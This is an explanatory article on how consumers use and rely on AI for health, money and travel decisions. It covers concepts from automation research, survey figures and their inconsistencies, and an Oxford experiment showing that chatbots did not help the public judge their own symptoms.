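# Consumer reliance on AI for health, financial and transport decisions: use, reliability and oversight

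## What counts as relying on AI, and when is a decision high-stakes?

Consumers rely on artificial intelligence (AI) when they let an AI system's output change what they do about their health, money or travel. Some of these systems are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions on almost any subject. Others do one job, such as checking symptoms, picking investment funds, giving directions or driving a car. Most of the patients, savers and travellers who use these systems have no training in the subject, whereas doctors, financial advisers and professional drivers who use AI can check it against what they know.

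Psychologists and engineers studied how people depend on machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in cockpits, on ships and in factories. Much of the vocabulary for describing reliance comes from that field, called human factors.

### Use, trust and reliance

A person can use an AI system without relying on it. Suppose a woman with a doctor's appointment already booked asks a chatbot about a rash. She has relied on the chatbot if its reply leads her to cancel the appointment, but not if she reads the reply and keeps the appointment as planned. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) defines reliance in much the same way, as behaviour that follows from a system's advice.

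Trust is different from reliance. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention that may or may not lead to behaviour. A driver may trust a navigation app but not use it because they have no time to set it up. People also depend on systems they distrust because they have no better option.

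Someone's answer to "do you trust AI?" is weak evidence of whether they will rely on it, and weaker evidence of whether they will do so at the right moments. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that people can trust AI highly and still judge poorly when its advice is right. Lee and See report an older, more surprising result, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the machine's failures in one test condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

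### From asking to handing over

The table sets out three degrees of reliance on AI, which differ in how much of the decision the person still makes.

| Degree of reliance | Health | Money | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | Asking a chatbot what a blood-test result means | Asking how a fixed-rate mortgage differs from a variable one | Checking an app for delays before leaving |
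| Following a recommendation | Staying at home because a symptom checker advised it | Moving savings into the fund an app suggested | Taking the turning the navigation app chose |
| Delegating the action | Wearing an insulin pump that adjusts the dose itself | Letting a service buy and sell investments in one's account | Riding in a driverless taxi |

Asking AI for information counts as reliance only when the answer changes what the person does, which often happens without their noticing. For example, someone who reads that a test result is "usually harmless" may never call their doctor. Delegation, which means letting an AI system carry out a decision without approving each step, matters more because it removes the pause in which a person might have caught a mistake. People can still reject a mistaken recommendation before acting on it, but when they delegate, they may first discover an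 error through the loss it causes.

### Relying too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering the effects on the people who work with the machine. A user's mistake may therefore begin with the design of the system.

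For AI advice the two failures fit into a simple grid.

| | Person follows the output | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse) | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means following an AI system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, extend over-reliance to include giving a system a task it should not be used for, and stress that people seldom over-rely on purpose.

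One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Union's AI Act uses the term. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to stay aware of this tendency. The article assumes that somebody has the job of overseeing, but a person typing symptoms into a phone is both the user and the overseer.

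Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. They add that trust should also be specific, changing with the function and situation. For example, a saver who finds that a chatbot explains pensions well still knows very little about how it handles drug doses.

Two papers disagree about whether over-reliance on AI is worse than under-reliance. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as more serious because being cautious is usually safe and being confidently wrong is not. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, argues that under-reliance can do as much harm and gets too little study. The disagreement mostly depends on what happens when a person ignores the AI. The first paper considers a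 trained health worker, who can rely on her training and colleagues instead. Under-reliance is the dangerous error for a man at home who ignores correct advice to call an ambulance, because he has only his hope that the problem is indigestion to go on.

### What the grid leaves out

The grid leaves out what the person would have done without the AI. Suppose the man with chest pain had already decided it was indigestion, and a chatbot wrongly agrees, so he stays at home. The grid records over-reliance, but the chatbot may have changed nothing, or it may have stopped him from ringing his sister, who would have told him to go in. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter method, which uses only cases where the person's first judgement and the AI's advice differ, and assesses whether the person switched when they should have. This requires a record of the first judgement, which 20 of the 22 experiments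 in their review obtained by having participants decide before they saw the advice. Outside a laboratory, hardly anyone writes down their own diagnosis before opening the app, so real-world figures for over-reliance are bound to be less precise than experimental ones.

A second gap is that the grid classifies a decision by how it turned out, which the person could not know when choosing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this produces contradictions, and an invented example shows how. Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The person cannot tell which 80, and follows the AI on 90 questions picked more or less at random. On average, she follows it wrongly 18 times and rejects it wrongly 8 times, so by the grid her main fault is over-reliance. But she gets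 74 answers right and would have got 80 by following the AI every time, so she should have relied on it more.

Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance as a probability, the chance that a person takes the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

They compare this figure with the one a perfectly rational decision-maker would reach with the same information. A higher figure indicates over-reliance, and a lower one indicates under-reliance. They then distinguish the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. In the invented case, a person with some skill at spotting the AI's mistakes could have beaten 80.

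The definition is statistically sounder than the grid, but it needs data that almost never exist for consumers, such as how often the AI is right in cases like theirs. The grid is good enough for most purposes, as long as no one treats a single bad outcome as proof of a foolish choice.

### Chatbots, purpose-built products and cars

How much we can know about a system's errors depends partly on what kind of system it is. A general-purpose chatbot is an AI assistant built for any subject, while a purpose-built product has one stated job, such as sorting skin lesions or managing a retirement account. EU law marks the difference with the term "intended purpose", which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. When a product has a stated purpose, testers can measure how often it makes errors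 on that task for a specific group of people. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task to test, so no single error rate describes it.

Customers cannot always tell a specialised tool from a general-purpose one. The Act's *Recital 100* notes that companies can build a general-purpose system into other systems. A pension app and a chatbot may therefore run on the same model. Ibrahim and colleagues also worry that a system that converses easily on every subject gives the impression of being competent in all of them.

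Driving automation has a more settled scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts it into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, known as driver assistance, the car helps with speed, steering or both while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within set limits, such as one city. Level 5 would remove those limits.

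The levels describe who is supposed to be watching, not how well the car drives. A driver who treats a level 2 car like a level 4 car has delegated a task that the system's design leaves with the driver.

### What raises the stakes

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake could do severe or irreversible harm, when there is little time to correct it, and when the user cannot check the answer. The more of these conditions that hold, the greater the harm from a wrong answer. Advice to wait and see about a possible stroke meets all three, unlike a bad restaurant recommendation, which meets none.

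The first condition has a legal counterpart. *Article 7* of the AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the law's high-risk list, including how extensive the possible harm is and whether it can easily be reversed. Under the article, outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights cannot count as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider whether a human can override the system and how far the people affected depend on its output.

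The time available to catch a mistake differs across the three fields. A driver may have a second or two, a patient may have hours, and a saver may have years to move out of an unsuitable fund, though the loss grows in the meantime. Money transferred to a fraudster can be gone the same afternoon. Extra time helps only if something prompts a person to check. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a whole day to notice that their ship was off course, and did not.

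The last condition, being unable to check the answer, almost always holds for consumers because they tend to ask about what they do not know. Poor answers from older tools often looked poor. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can state invented facts in the same fluent and often confident prose as true ones, which removes a cue readers would normally use. People readily notice a wrong turning on a familiar road, but a false statement about how two medicines interact reads just like a true one.

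### Why average accuracy is not enough

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask an AI system about their symptoms, and 20 of them have an emergency. The system recognises 15 of the emergencies, misses 5, and correctly tells the other 980 people that they can wait. It is right 99.5% of the time but misses a quarter of the people who need urgent care.

The high score comes almost entirely from the 980 easy cases. A system that told all thousand people to stay at home would score 98% and miss every emergency. A system that caught all 20 emergencies but also sent 50 people to hospital unnecessarily would score 95%, the lowest of the three, but might well be the best choice. Average accuracy is not enough to decide whether to rely on a system, because a missed heart attack and an unnecessary trip lower the score by the same amount.

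Of the 985 people told to wait, 5 are in danger, or 1 in 197. If they all went to hospital anyway, 980 would go needlessly so that 5 could get help. Going anyway is the better policy if one missed emergency is worse than 196 needless trips. That is surely true for a condition that kills within hours, but perhaps not for an infection that will become obvious by the next day. The risk also varies from person to person. Someone with crushing chest pain faces a much higher risk than 1 in 197 and should give the advice to wait less weight.

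Alarms are also less reliable when the condition is rare. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a breast-cancer screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and the test finds 8 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result have cancer. Many people, including doctors, guess far higher because they give too little weight to how rare the disease is.

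An AI system can make that habit worse. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people sorted invented patients into colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI tool's help. When the training data contained too many dengue cases, participants became worse at telling when to follow the tool. The tool's skew and the participants' neglect of dengue's rarity reinforced each other. The study was small and its patients were fictitious, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is in daily life.

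False alarms also do harm later. Parasuraman and Riley name them as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. The 50 people whom an oversensitive system sent to hospital unnecessarily will now doubt its warnings, and some of them will one day have a real emergency.

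## How many people use AI for health, money and travel decisions, and why?

Between a quarter and a third of American adults now say they ask AI about their health. Estimates of how many adults use it for money matters range from about one in seven to more than half, largely because pollsters ask different questions. Fewer pollsters ask about travel, although finding a route is one of the most common everyday uses of AI. Nearly all of these figures measure use rather than reliance, which only a handful of survey questions cover.

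### What the surveys found

EY, an accounting and consulting firm, ran the widest survey, questioning 18,152 adults in 23 markets about the previous six months. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports that 26% had described symptoms to an AI system and asked what might be wrong, up from 19% a year earlier. The share using AI to find the best route rose from 27% to 31%, the share using it to plan travel from 17% to 25%, and the share using a self-driving vehicle from 5% to 9%.

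Some respondents had delegated decisions to AI as well as asking it for advice. Of all respondents, 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf, and 11% had let it manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention. EY's press release on the same survey, *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), reports that 49% had used AI to support savings and investment decisions.

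Several American surveys are narrower in scope but use more precise questions. On health, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a poll by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation. KFF (2026), which studies health policy, ran another. The polling company Gallup ran a third for West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with healthcare costs. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) gives the results.

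Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* describes a Gallup study paid for by Edward Jones, a financial advice firm. The study's American fieldwork ran from 20 March to 6 April 2026, according to Georgia CEO's *More than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* (2026). The other two surveys on money are the *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, and a poll by TD Bank (2026).

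| Survey | Fieldwork and sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026, 3,488 adults | Ever using chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34%, including 25% for the cause of symptoms |
| KFF | February–March 2026, 1,343 adults | Seeking health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% (physical health 29%, mental health 16%) |
| West Health | October–December 2025, 5,660 adults | Having used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
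| Kemp | March–April 2026, 5,075 adults aged 21 and over | Sources of financial guidance in the past year | AI: 18% of those who sought guidance |
| Consumer Reports | September–October 2025, 4,073 adults | Ever using a financial service in which AI acted without preset rules | 1% yes, 29% unsure |
| TD Bank | February 2026, 2,504 adults | Using AI to help with financial management decisions | 55% |

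### Why the figures differ

Published figures disagree partly because they describe different groups. In the published questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of chatbot users say they ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms. But only 51% of U.S. adults use chatbots, so the share of all U.S. adults who do this is about 25%.

In Gallup's study on money, three-quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance, and 18% of those had used AI, or about 14% of all adults. Morga (2026) covered the study under the headline *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, which applied the 18% figure to the whole country. It also described "another 70%" as not trusting AI. Gallup asked all adults about their confidence, so that 70% may include some AI users.

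Survey questions about the past year also group people who used AI for health once with people who use it every day. In June 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 510 adults how often they had used a language model for health in the past year. *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports that 49% had done so at least once, including 20% who had done so only once or twice and 29% who did so monthly or more.

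The best evidence that use is growing comes from polls that repeat the same question. KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

People also disagree about what counts as AI, and West Health's figures show how much this can matter. Its headline figure is that 25% of adults have used AI for health information. But a results page from the survey, West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, shows that 23% of all respondents had asked AI about physical symptoms in the past 30 days. According to West Health, this group makes up 58% of recent users. That would put recent users at about 40% of adults, far more than the 25% who had supposedly used AI for health at all. The other topics on the page give almost the same result.

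The most likely explanation is that some people answer no to a general question about AI but then recognise something they do in a list of specific uses. Gallup also defined AI broadly. The options in West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* include fitness trackers, symptom checkers and the AI summaries above web search results. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 55% of recent users had used AI within a web search and 61% had used a chatbot. People who read an AI summary may think they are just searching the web, even if a pollster counts it as using AI.

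The money figures vary even more because "using AI for finances" can mean many different things. EY does not give the wording behind its 49%, and the specific uses it lists are much less common. For example, 21% used AI agents for financial product recommendations, and 18% used AI for budgeting, household finances and trading support. The 49% could still be right if different people used AI for different things. But the release also compares graduates who find AI helpful for detecting fraud with less educated people who use it for this, as if the two were the same measure. The 49% is probably best read as the share who had any contact with AI while thinking about money.

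TD Bank's figures have a similar problem. The bank reports that use of AI for personal finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year. The 10% figure, for all Americans, comes from its *AI Insights Report* (2025), which also states that 61% of millennials were already using AI for financial tasks. Millennials made up 28% of the bank's 2026 sample. If their share was similar in 2025, they alone would bring that year's total to about 17%. The bank also changed polling companies between the two surveys. Use may well have grown quickly, but these surveys can't reliably measure the increase.

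EY found that 11% of respondents had let AI act for them in the past six months, while Consumer Reports found that 1% of Americans had ever done so. The longer period should have produced the higher figure, but Consumer Reports first defined an AI agent and excluded automatic transfers and retirement funds that follow a preset schedule. Even so, most of the 1% described routine automation, such as overdraft protection. Some of EY's respondents probably counted such automation too. Differences between countries may also explain part of the gap, since EY found that use of AI that acts for people was about twice as common in its leading group of markets as in the rest.

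### Who answers, and who pays for the survey

Pew, KFF, Gallup and Consumer Reports used probability samples, made up of people invited at random, usually from a list of addresses or telephone numbers. TD Bank's pollster used an online panel whose members had agreed to take surveys. EY set quotas for age, gender and location, and warns that its results for India, China, Brazil and Japan represent only people with internet access.

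People who take online surveys for small rewards are likely to be more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and sex. Quotas can therefore give a sample the right number of women over 60 without ensuring that they are as wary of technology as other women over 60. Probability samples can also be unrepresentative, because many people don't take part. Of the people Pew invited to this survey, 86% answered, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights its results to correct for this, which works only if the people who took part resemble those who did not in characteristics the weighting doesn't cover.

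Sponsors also have differing interests in the results. EY advises companies on adopting AI, and its report ends with recommendations for business leaders, so evidence of rapid adoption helps its case. Edward Jones employs human advisers and gains from evidence that people trust them more than software. These interests can affect which questions a pollster asks and which answers are headlined, though they don't make the figures false. The probability samples on health come from organisations with different interests and agree fairly closely, which is some reassurance.

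### Did one person in eleven use a self-driving vehicle?

The 9% in EY is hard to believe if it means driverless taxis. EY gives each of its 23 markets equal weight, so the national shares must add up to 207 percentage points. In early 2026 companies were selling driverless rides in a limited number of cities, chiefly in the United States, China and the Gulf. If five of EY's markets had such a service and nobody in the other 18 took a ride, an average of about 41% of adults in those five would have needed to take one within six months, including people who live hundreds of miles from the nearest service. Rides taken by tourists would lower that figure slightly.

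Many respondents must have meant something else. EY describes the survey item in one place as "using a self-driving vehicle" and elsewhere as using "a self-driving vehicle or taxi", and people who own a car with driver assistance could easily say yes to the first wording. Others may have been thinking of an automated airport train or a trial of a driverless shuttle bus.

Careless answers also distort figures for rare behaviour far more than those for common behaviour. If 5% of respondents answered at random and half of them chose yes, they would add about 2.5 points to the figure for an activity nobody had done. That would hardly affect the 31% figure for route-finding, but it would account for more than a quarter of the 9% figure. The same caution applies to the 11% figure for letting AI manage finances.

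The rise from 5% to 9% may still reflect a real change, such as more cars with driver assistance on the road. If so, some of these people mistake driver assistance for self-driving. The survey does not distinguish them from passengers in driverless taxis, and only the passengers are using the vehicle as intended.

### What company counts add

Companies can count use directly, without relying on people's memory. In January 2026, OpenAI said about 230 million people a week asked its chatbot, ChatGPT, health questions, a figure EY repeats. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly number at more than 300 million by July. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gave earlier counts of more than 40 million daily health users, with health questions making up over 5% of all messages.

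These numbers clearly show that the habit is widespread, and they don't depend on what survey respondents think AI is. But OpenAI decides what counts as a health question, and it may count a request for a high-protein recipe as well as a question about chest pain. The total presumably includes nurses and medical students. The rise of roughly 30% in half a year may also reflect growth in ChatGPT's overall audience. The main limitation is that message logs don't show what people did next. OpenAI published the July figure while launching a health product, so it had a reason to choose the largest defensible count.

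OpenAI also reports, in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. It treats this as a sign that people turn to ChatGPT when clinics are closed. But questions spread evenly around the clock would give much the same result, because 63% of the hours in a day fall outside that window, or 73% of the hours in a week if clinics also close at weekends. People sleep for part of that time, so the figure may still point to some extra demand in the evenings. Better evidence comes from West Health, where 42% of recent users said one reason they used AI was wanting help outside business hours.

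### Why people ask AI

Speed is the most common reason for using AI for health. West Health asked people who had used AI in the past 30 days whether each reason applied to them, while KFF asked people who had used it in the past year which reasons were major. The two columns below therefore measure slightly different things.

| Reason | West Health: reason applied | KFF: major reason |
|---|---|---|
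| Speed | 71% wanted answers quickly | 65% wanted quick information or support |
| Preparation | 59% preferred to research before seeing a doctor | 41% wanted to look things up before deciding whether to see one |
| Cost | 27% did not want to pay for a visit, 14% could not | 19% could not afford a visit |
| Access | 21% had no time to make an appointment, 16% could not reach a provider | 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment |
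| Embarrassment or privacy | 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person | 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately |

Cost and access rank low in the table, but for some groups they are among the main reasons. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% told West Health's pollsters that they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Someone with good insurance and a doctor can use a chatbot to prepare for a visit, but someone with neither may have no other adviser available and no one to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

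In the West Health survey, 21% of recent users said they turned to AI partly because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. Chatbots don't show impatience, which probably makes them attractive whatever the quality of their answers.

There is less evidence about why people use AI for money decisions. In a poll for TD Bank (2025), 48% agreed that AI could help them avoid embarrassing discussions with bank staff. This suggests that shame about debt or ignorance plays a part, although agreeing with a pollster's statement is weaker evidence than volunteering a reason. When EY asked what benefits people expect when organisations use AI, 57% chose faster service, 57% chose lower prices and only 25% chose having fewer decisions to make. If the same is true of the AI tools consumers use themselves, people who hand over a task mostly want to save time or money and would happily still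 make the decision themselves.

Pollsters rarely ask why people follow route apps, perhaps because the answer seems obvious. The apps have information about traffic jams ahead that drivers lack.

### Who uses AI most

In almost every survey, younger adults use AI more than older adults. In KFF's survey, 36% of people aged 18 to 29 had used it for physical health in the past year and 28% for mental health. Among people aged 50 and over, 8% had used it for mental health. Kemp reports that about one in four Gen Z and millennial Americans had used AI for financial guidance, compared with 7% of baby boomers. Use also varies with work and education. EY reports that 28% of full-time workers had used AI to recommend financial products, compared with 7% of retirees.

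The link between income and AI use is less clear. Kikuchi and colleagues found that people with higher incomes, people with four-year degrees and Asian Americans were more likely to use chatbots for health. But KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, and that Black and Hispanic adults were more likely to have done so than White adults. KFF found no such differences for physical health. Uninsured and Hispanic adults are younger on average, so age explains some of the pattern.

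Financial guidance shows a similar but smaller split. Gallup grouped people by whether their finances supported the life they wanted. Among those who sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed used AI, compared with 15% of the financially fulfilled. The gap in human help was much wider, with only 14% of the stressed having worked with a professional adviser, compared with 60% of the fulfilled. AI use therefore varies much less with people's circumstances than access to someone who could check its answers does.

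### Using AI instead of a professional

KFF asked people who had used AI for health whether they later followed up with a professional. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% had seen or contacted a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who had asked about mental health had followed up with a mental health professional. Roughly 12% of all adults had asked AI about physical health and not followed up, and 9% had done so for mental health. Among all adults aged 18 to 29, the share for physical health was 21%, about twice that among older people.

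The share of users who don't follow up with a doctor is a poor measure of how often AI replaces one, because many questions never needed a doctor. Someone who asks how long a cold lasts and then waits for it to pass has not given up any care. KFF's figures also come from small groups, 407 people who used AI for physical health and 234 who used it for mental health, so they could be off by 6 to 8 percentage points.

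West Health and Gallup asked people whether, because of what AI told them, they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they otherwise would have seen (*Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). This more specific question comes close to measuring reliance. Among recent users, 14% said yes. West Health estimates that this represents about 14 million adults, which fits the larger count of recent users, around 40% of adults. If only 25% of adults were recent users, 14% of them would be about 9 million.

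Either number is large for a single month, though respondents had to guess what they would otherwise have done. Some of the missed visits may have been unnecessary, while skipping others may have been dangerous, depending on whether the advice was right. In the same survey, 19% of users believed that AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% had received advice they considered unsafe, though neither group could easily know whether they were right.

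Gallup did not ask a matching question about money. Among people who seek financial guidance, only 32% had used an adviser, while 73% had done their own research online, so AI is probably replacing search engines more than advisers. In transport, AI clearly replaces a professional only in driverless taxis, where software does the work of a paid driver. Route apps mostly replace maps or the driver's own memory.

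### Do people use what they say they distrust?

Seven in ten respondents to EY's survey agreed that human oversight remains essential, and 16% had recently let AI act on their behalf. These two figures do not show that anyone behaved inconsistently, because all of the 16% could be among the 30% who did not call oversight essential. EY presents its findings as showing that people claim to distrust AI but use it anyway, but it does not report how many of the 16% called oversight essential.

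Most uses that EY counts leave the final decision to the user, and people's comfort with AI also depends on the task. In a Consumer Reports survey, 80% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI finding the fastest way through traffic, but only 20% with AI approving or denying mortgages. When EY asked about investment decisions, 53% preferred AI as an assistant, 14% wanted it to act alone and 33% would not use it. A Canadian poll by Ipsos (2026) found that 39% favoured AI-supported human help with a budget, but 53% wanted a human alone for retirement planning. A bad route usually wastes only a few minutes, and people seem, reasonably, to give AI more freedom where mistakes do less harm.

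Some apparent distrust of AI is about banks, employers or hospitals using it to judge people. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans, hiring or priority for a medical procedure. Someone who objects to these uses can still ask a chatbot to explain a mortgage.

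Some people also rely on AI tools that worry them, which selective use does not explain. Of the adults who had put personal medical information into an AI tool, 65% told KFF they were concerned about its privacy. A third of the recent users in West Health's survey distrusted the health information AI gave them, and only 4% strongly trusted it. Lee and See point out that people depend on systems they distrust when they have no better option, which fits the users who cannot afford a doctor. For others, the convenience may outweigh the worry.

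To choose well, people also need to know when AI is likely to be wrong, and frequent use does not seem to teach them this. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But on a quiz of 12 statements about AI, daily users averaged 49% correct, and the whole sample 48%. KFF found that 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly felt able to tell true from false health information from chatbots, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never, but it did not test whether they could.

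## Do chatbots help people judge their own symptoms?

Chatbots that diagnose written cases well have so far given ordinary people little help in working out what is wrong with them or where to go for care. The main evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), an Oxford experiment that used chatbots from 2024. People who consulted a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their usual sources, and were worse at naming what might be wrong. Newer research suggests that chatbots do better when they interview the user before answering, but most of it measures the chatbot's diagnosis rather than the user's decision.

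### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in daily life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised the scenarios until all three agreed on how urgently each patient needed care, a judgement known as triage. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

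The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Most did this for two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 responses. An answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one condition matched the doctors' list.

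| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Chatbot alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

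GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full text of the scenario, but only 65.7% of the time when a participant described the scenario in a chat, a drop of 29 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 31 points between the chat and the participants' final answers, so at most about half of the people who saw a relevant condition went on to name it.

Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which favoured long lists. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.33 in their answers and so had fewer chances of a match. But the control group was scored the same way, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

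For a patient, the level of care usually matters more than the name of the disease. Someone who mistakes a blood clot in the lung for pneumonia but still calls an ambulance has chosen the right level of care. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose correctly. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to choose less urgent care than the patient needed. The margin of error on each comparison is between five and six percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from chatbots but not a small one.

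People who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing care and did worse at identifying the problem. Nobody had told them this, and they were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why users did so much worse than the models alone. In 16, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be "related to stress", which invited narrow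 answers.

Participants also struggled to pick the right condition from the chatbots' suggestions. The doctors' lists included 34.0% of the conditions that chatbots mentioned and 38.7% of those in participants' final answers, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by writing, "the AI seemed pretty confident". A confident tone is a poor guide because, as Ibrahim and colleagues warned, a chatbot can state true and false things in the same tone.

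The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a chatbot began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the patient's illness. One chatbot recommended calling both a partial American telephone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

In the best-known example, two participants described the subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar messages, and it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. University of Oxford (2026) lists very different answers to slightly different questions among the study's main findings. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the example is partly another case of a user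 leaving out the decisive fact. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because both participants had reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together can also mean meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

Some users did catch errors. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion. Another held back a symptom on purpose, then used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

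### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often cite exam results as evidence of medical ability. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 medical licensing questions from the MedQA collection that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%. But in several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

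Exam questions leave out much of what the users found hard. The question writer has already chosen the relevant symptoms and described them in medical language, and the correct answer is one of a few options. A high score therefore shows that the model knows the medicine, but not whether it will notice that a frightened person has forgotten to mention something, or whether that person will understand the reply.

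Simulated patients did better than real people, even though they seem a more suitable test because they hold a conversation. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results. The simulated patients' choices were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

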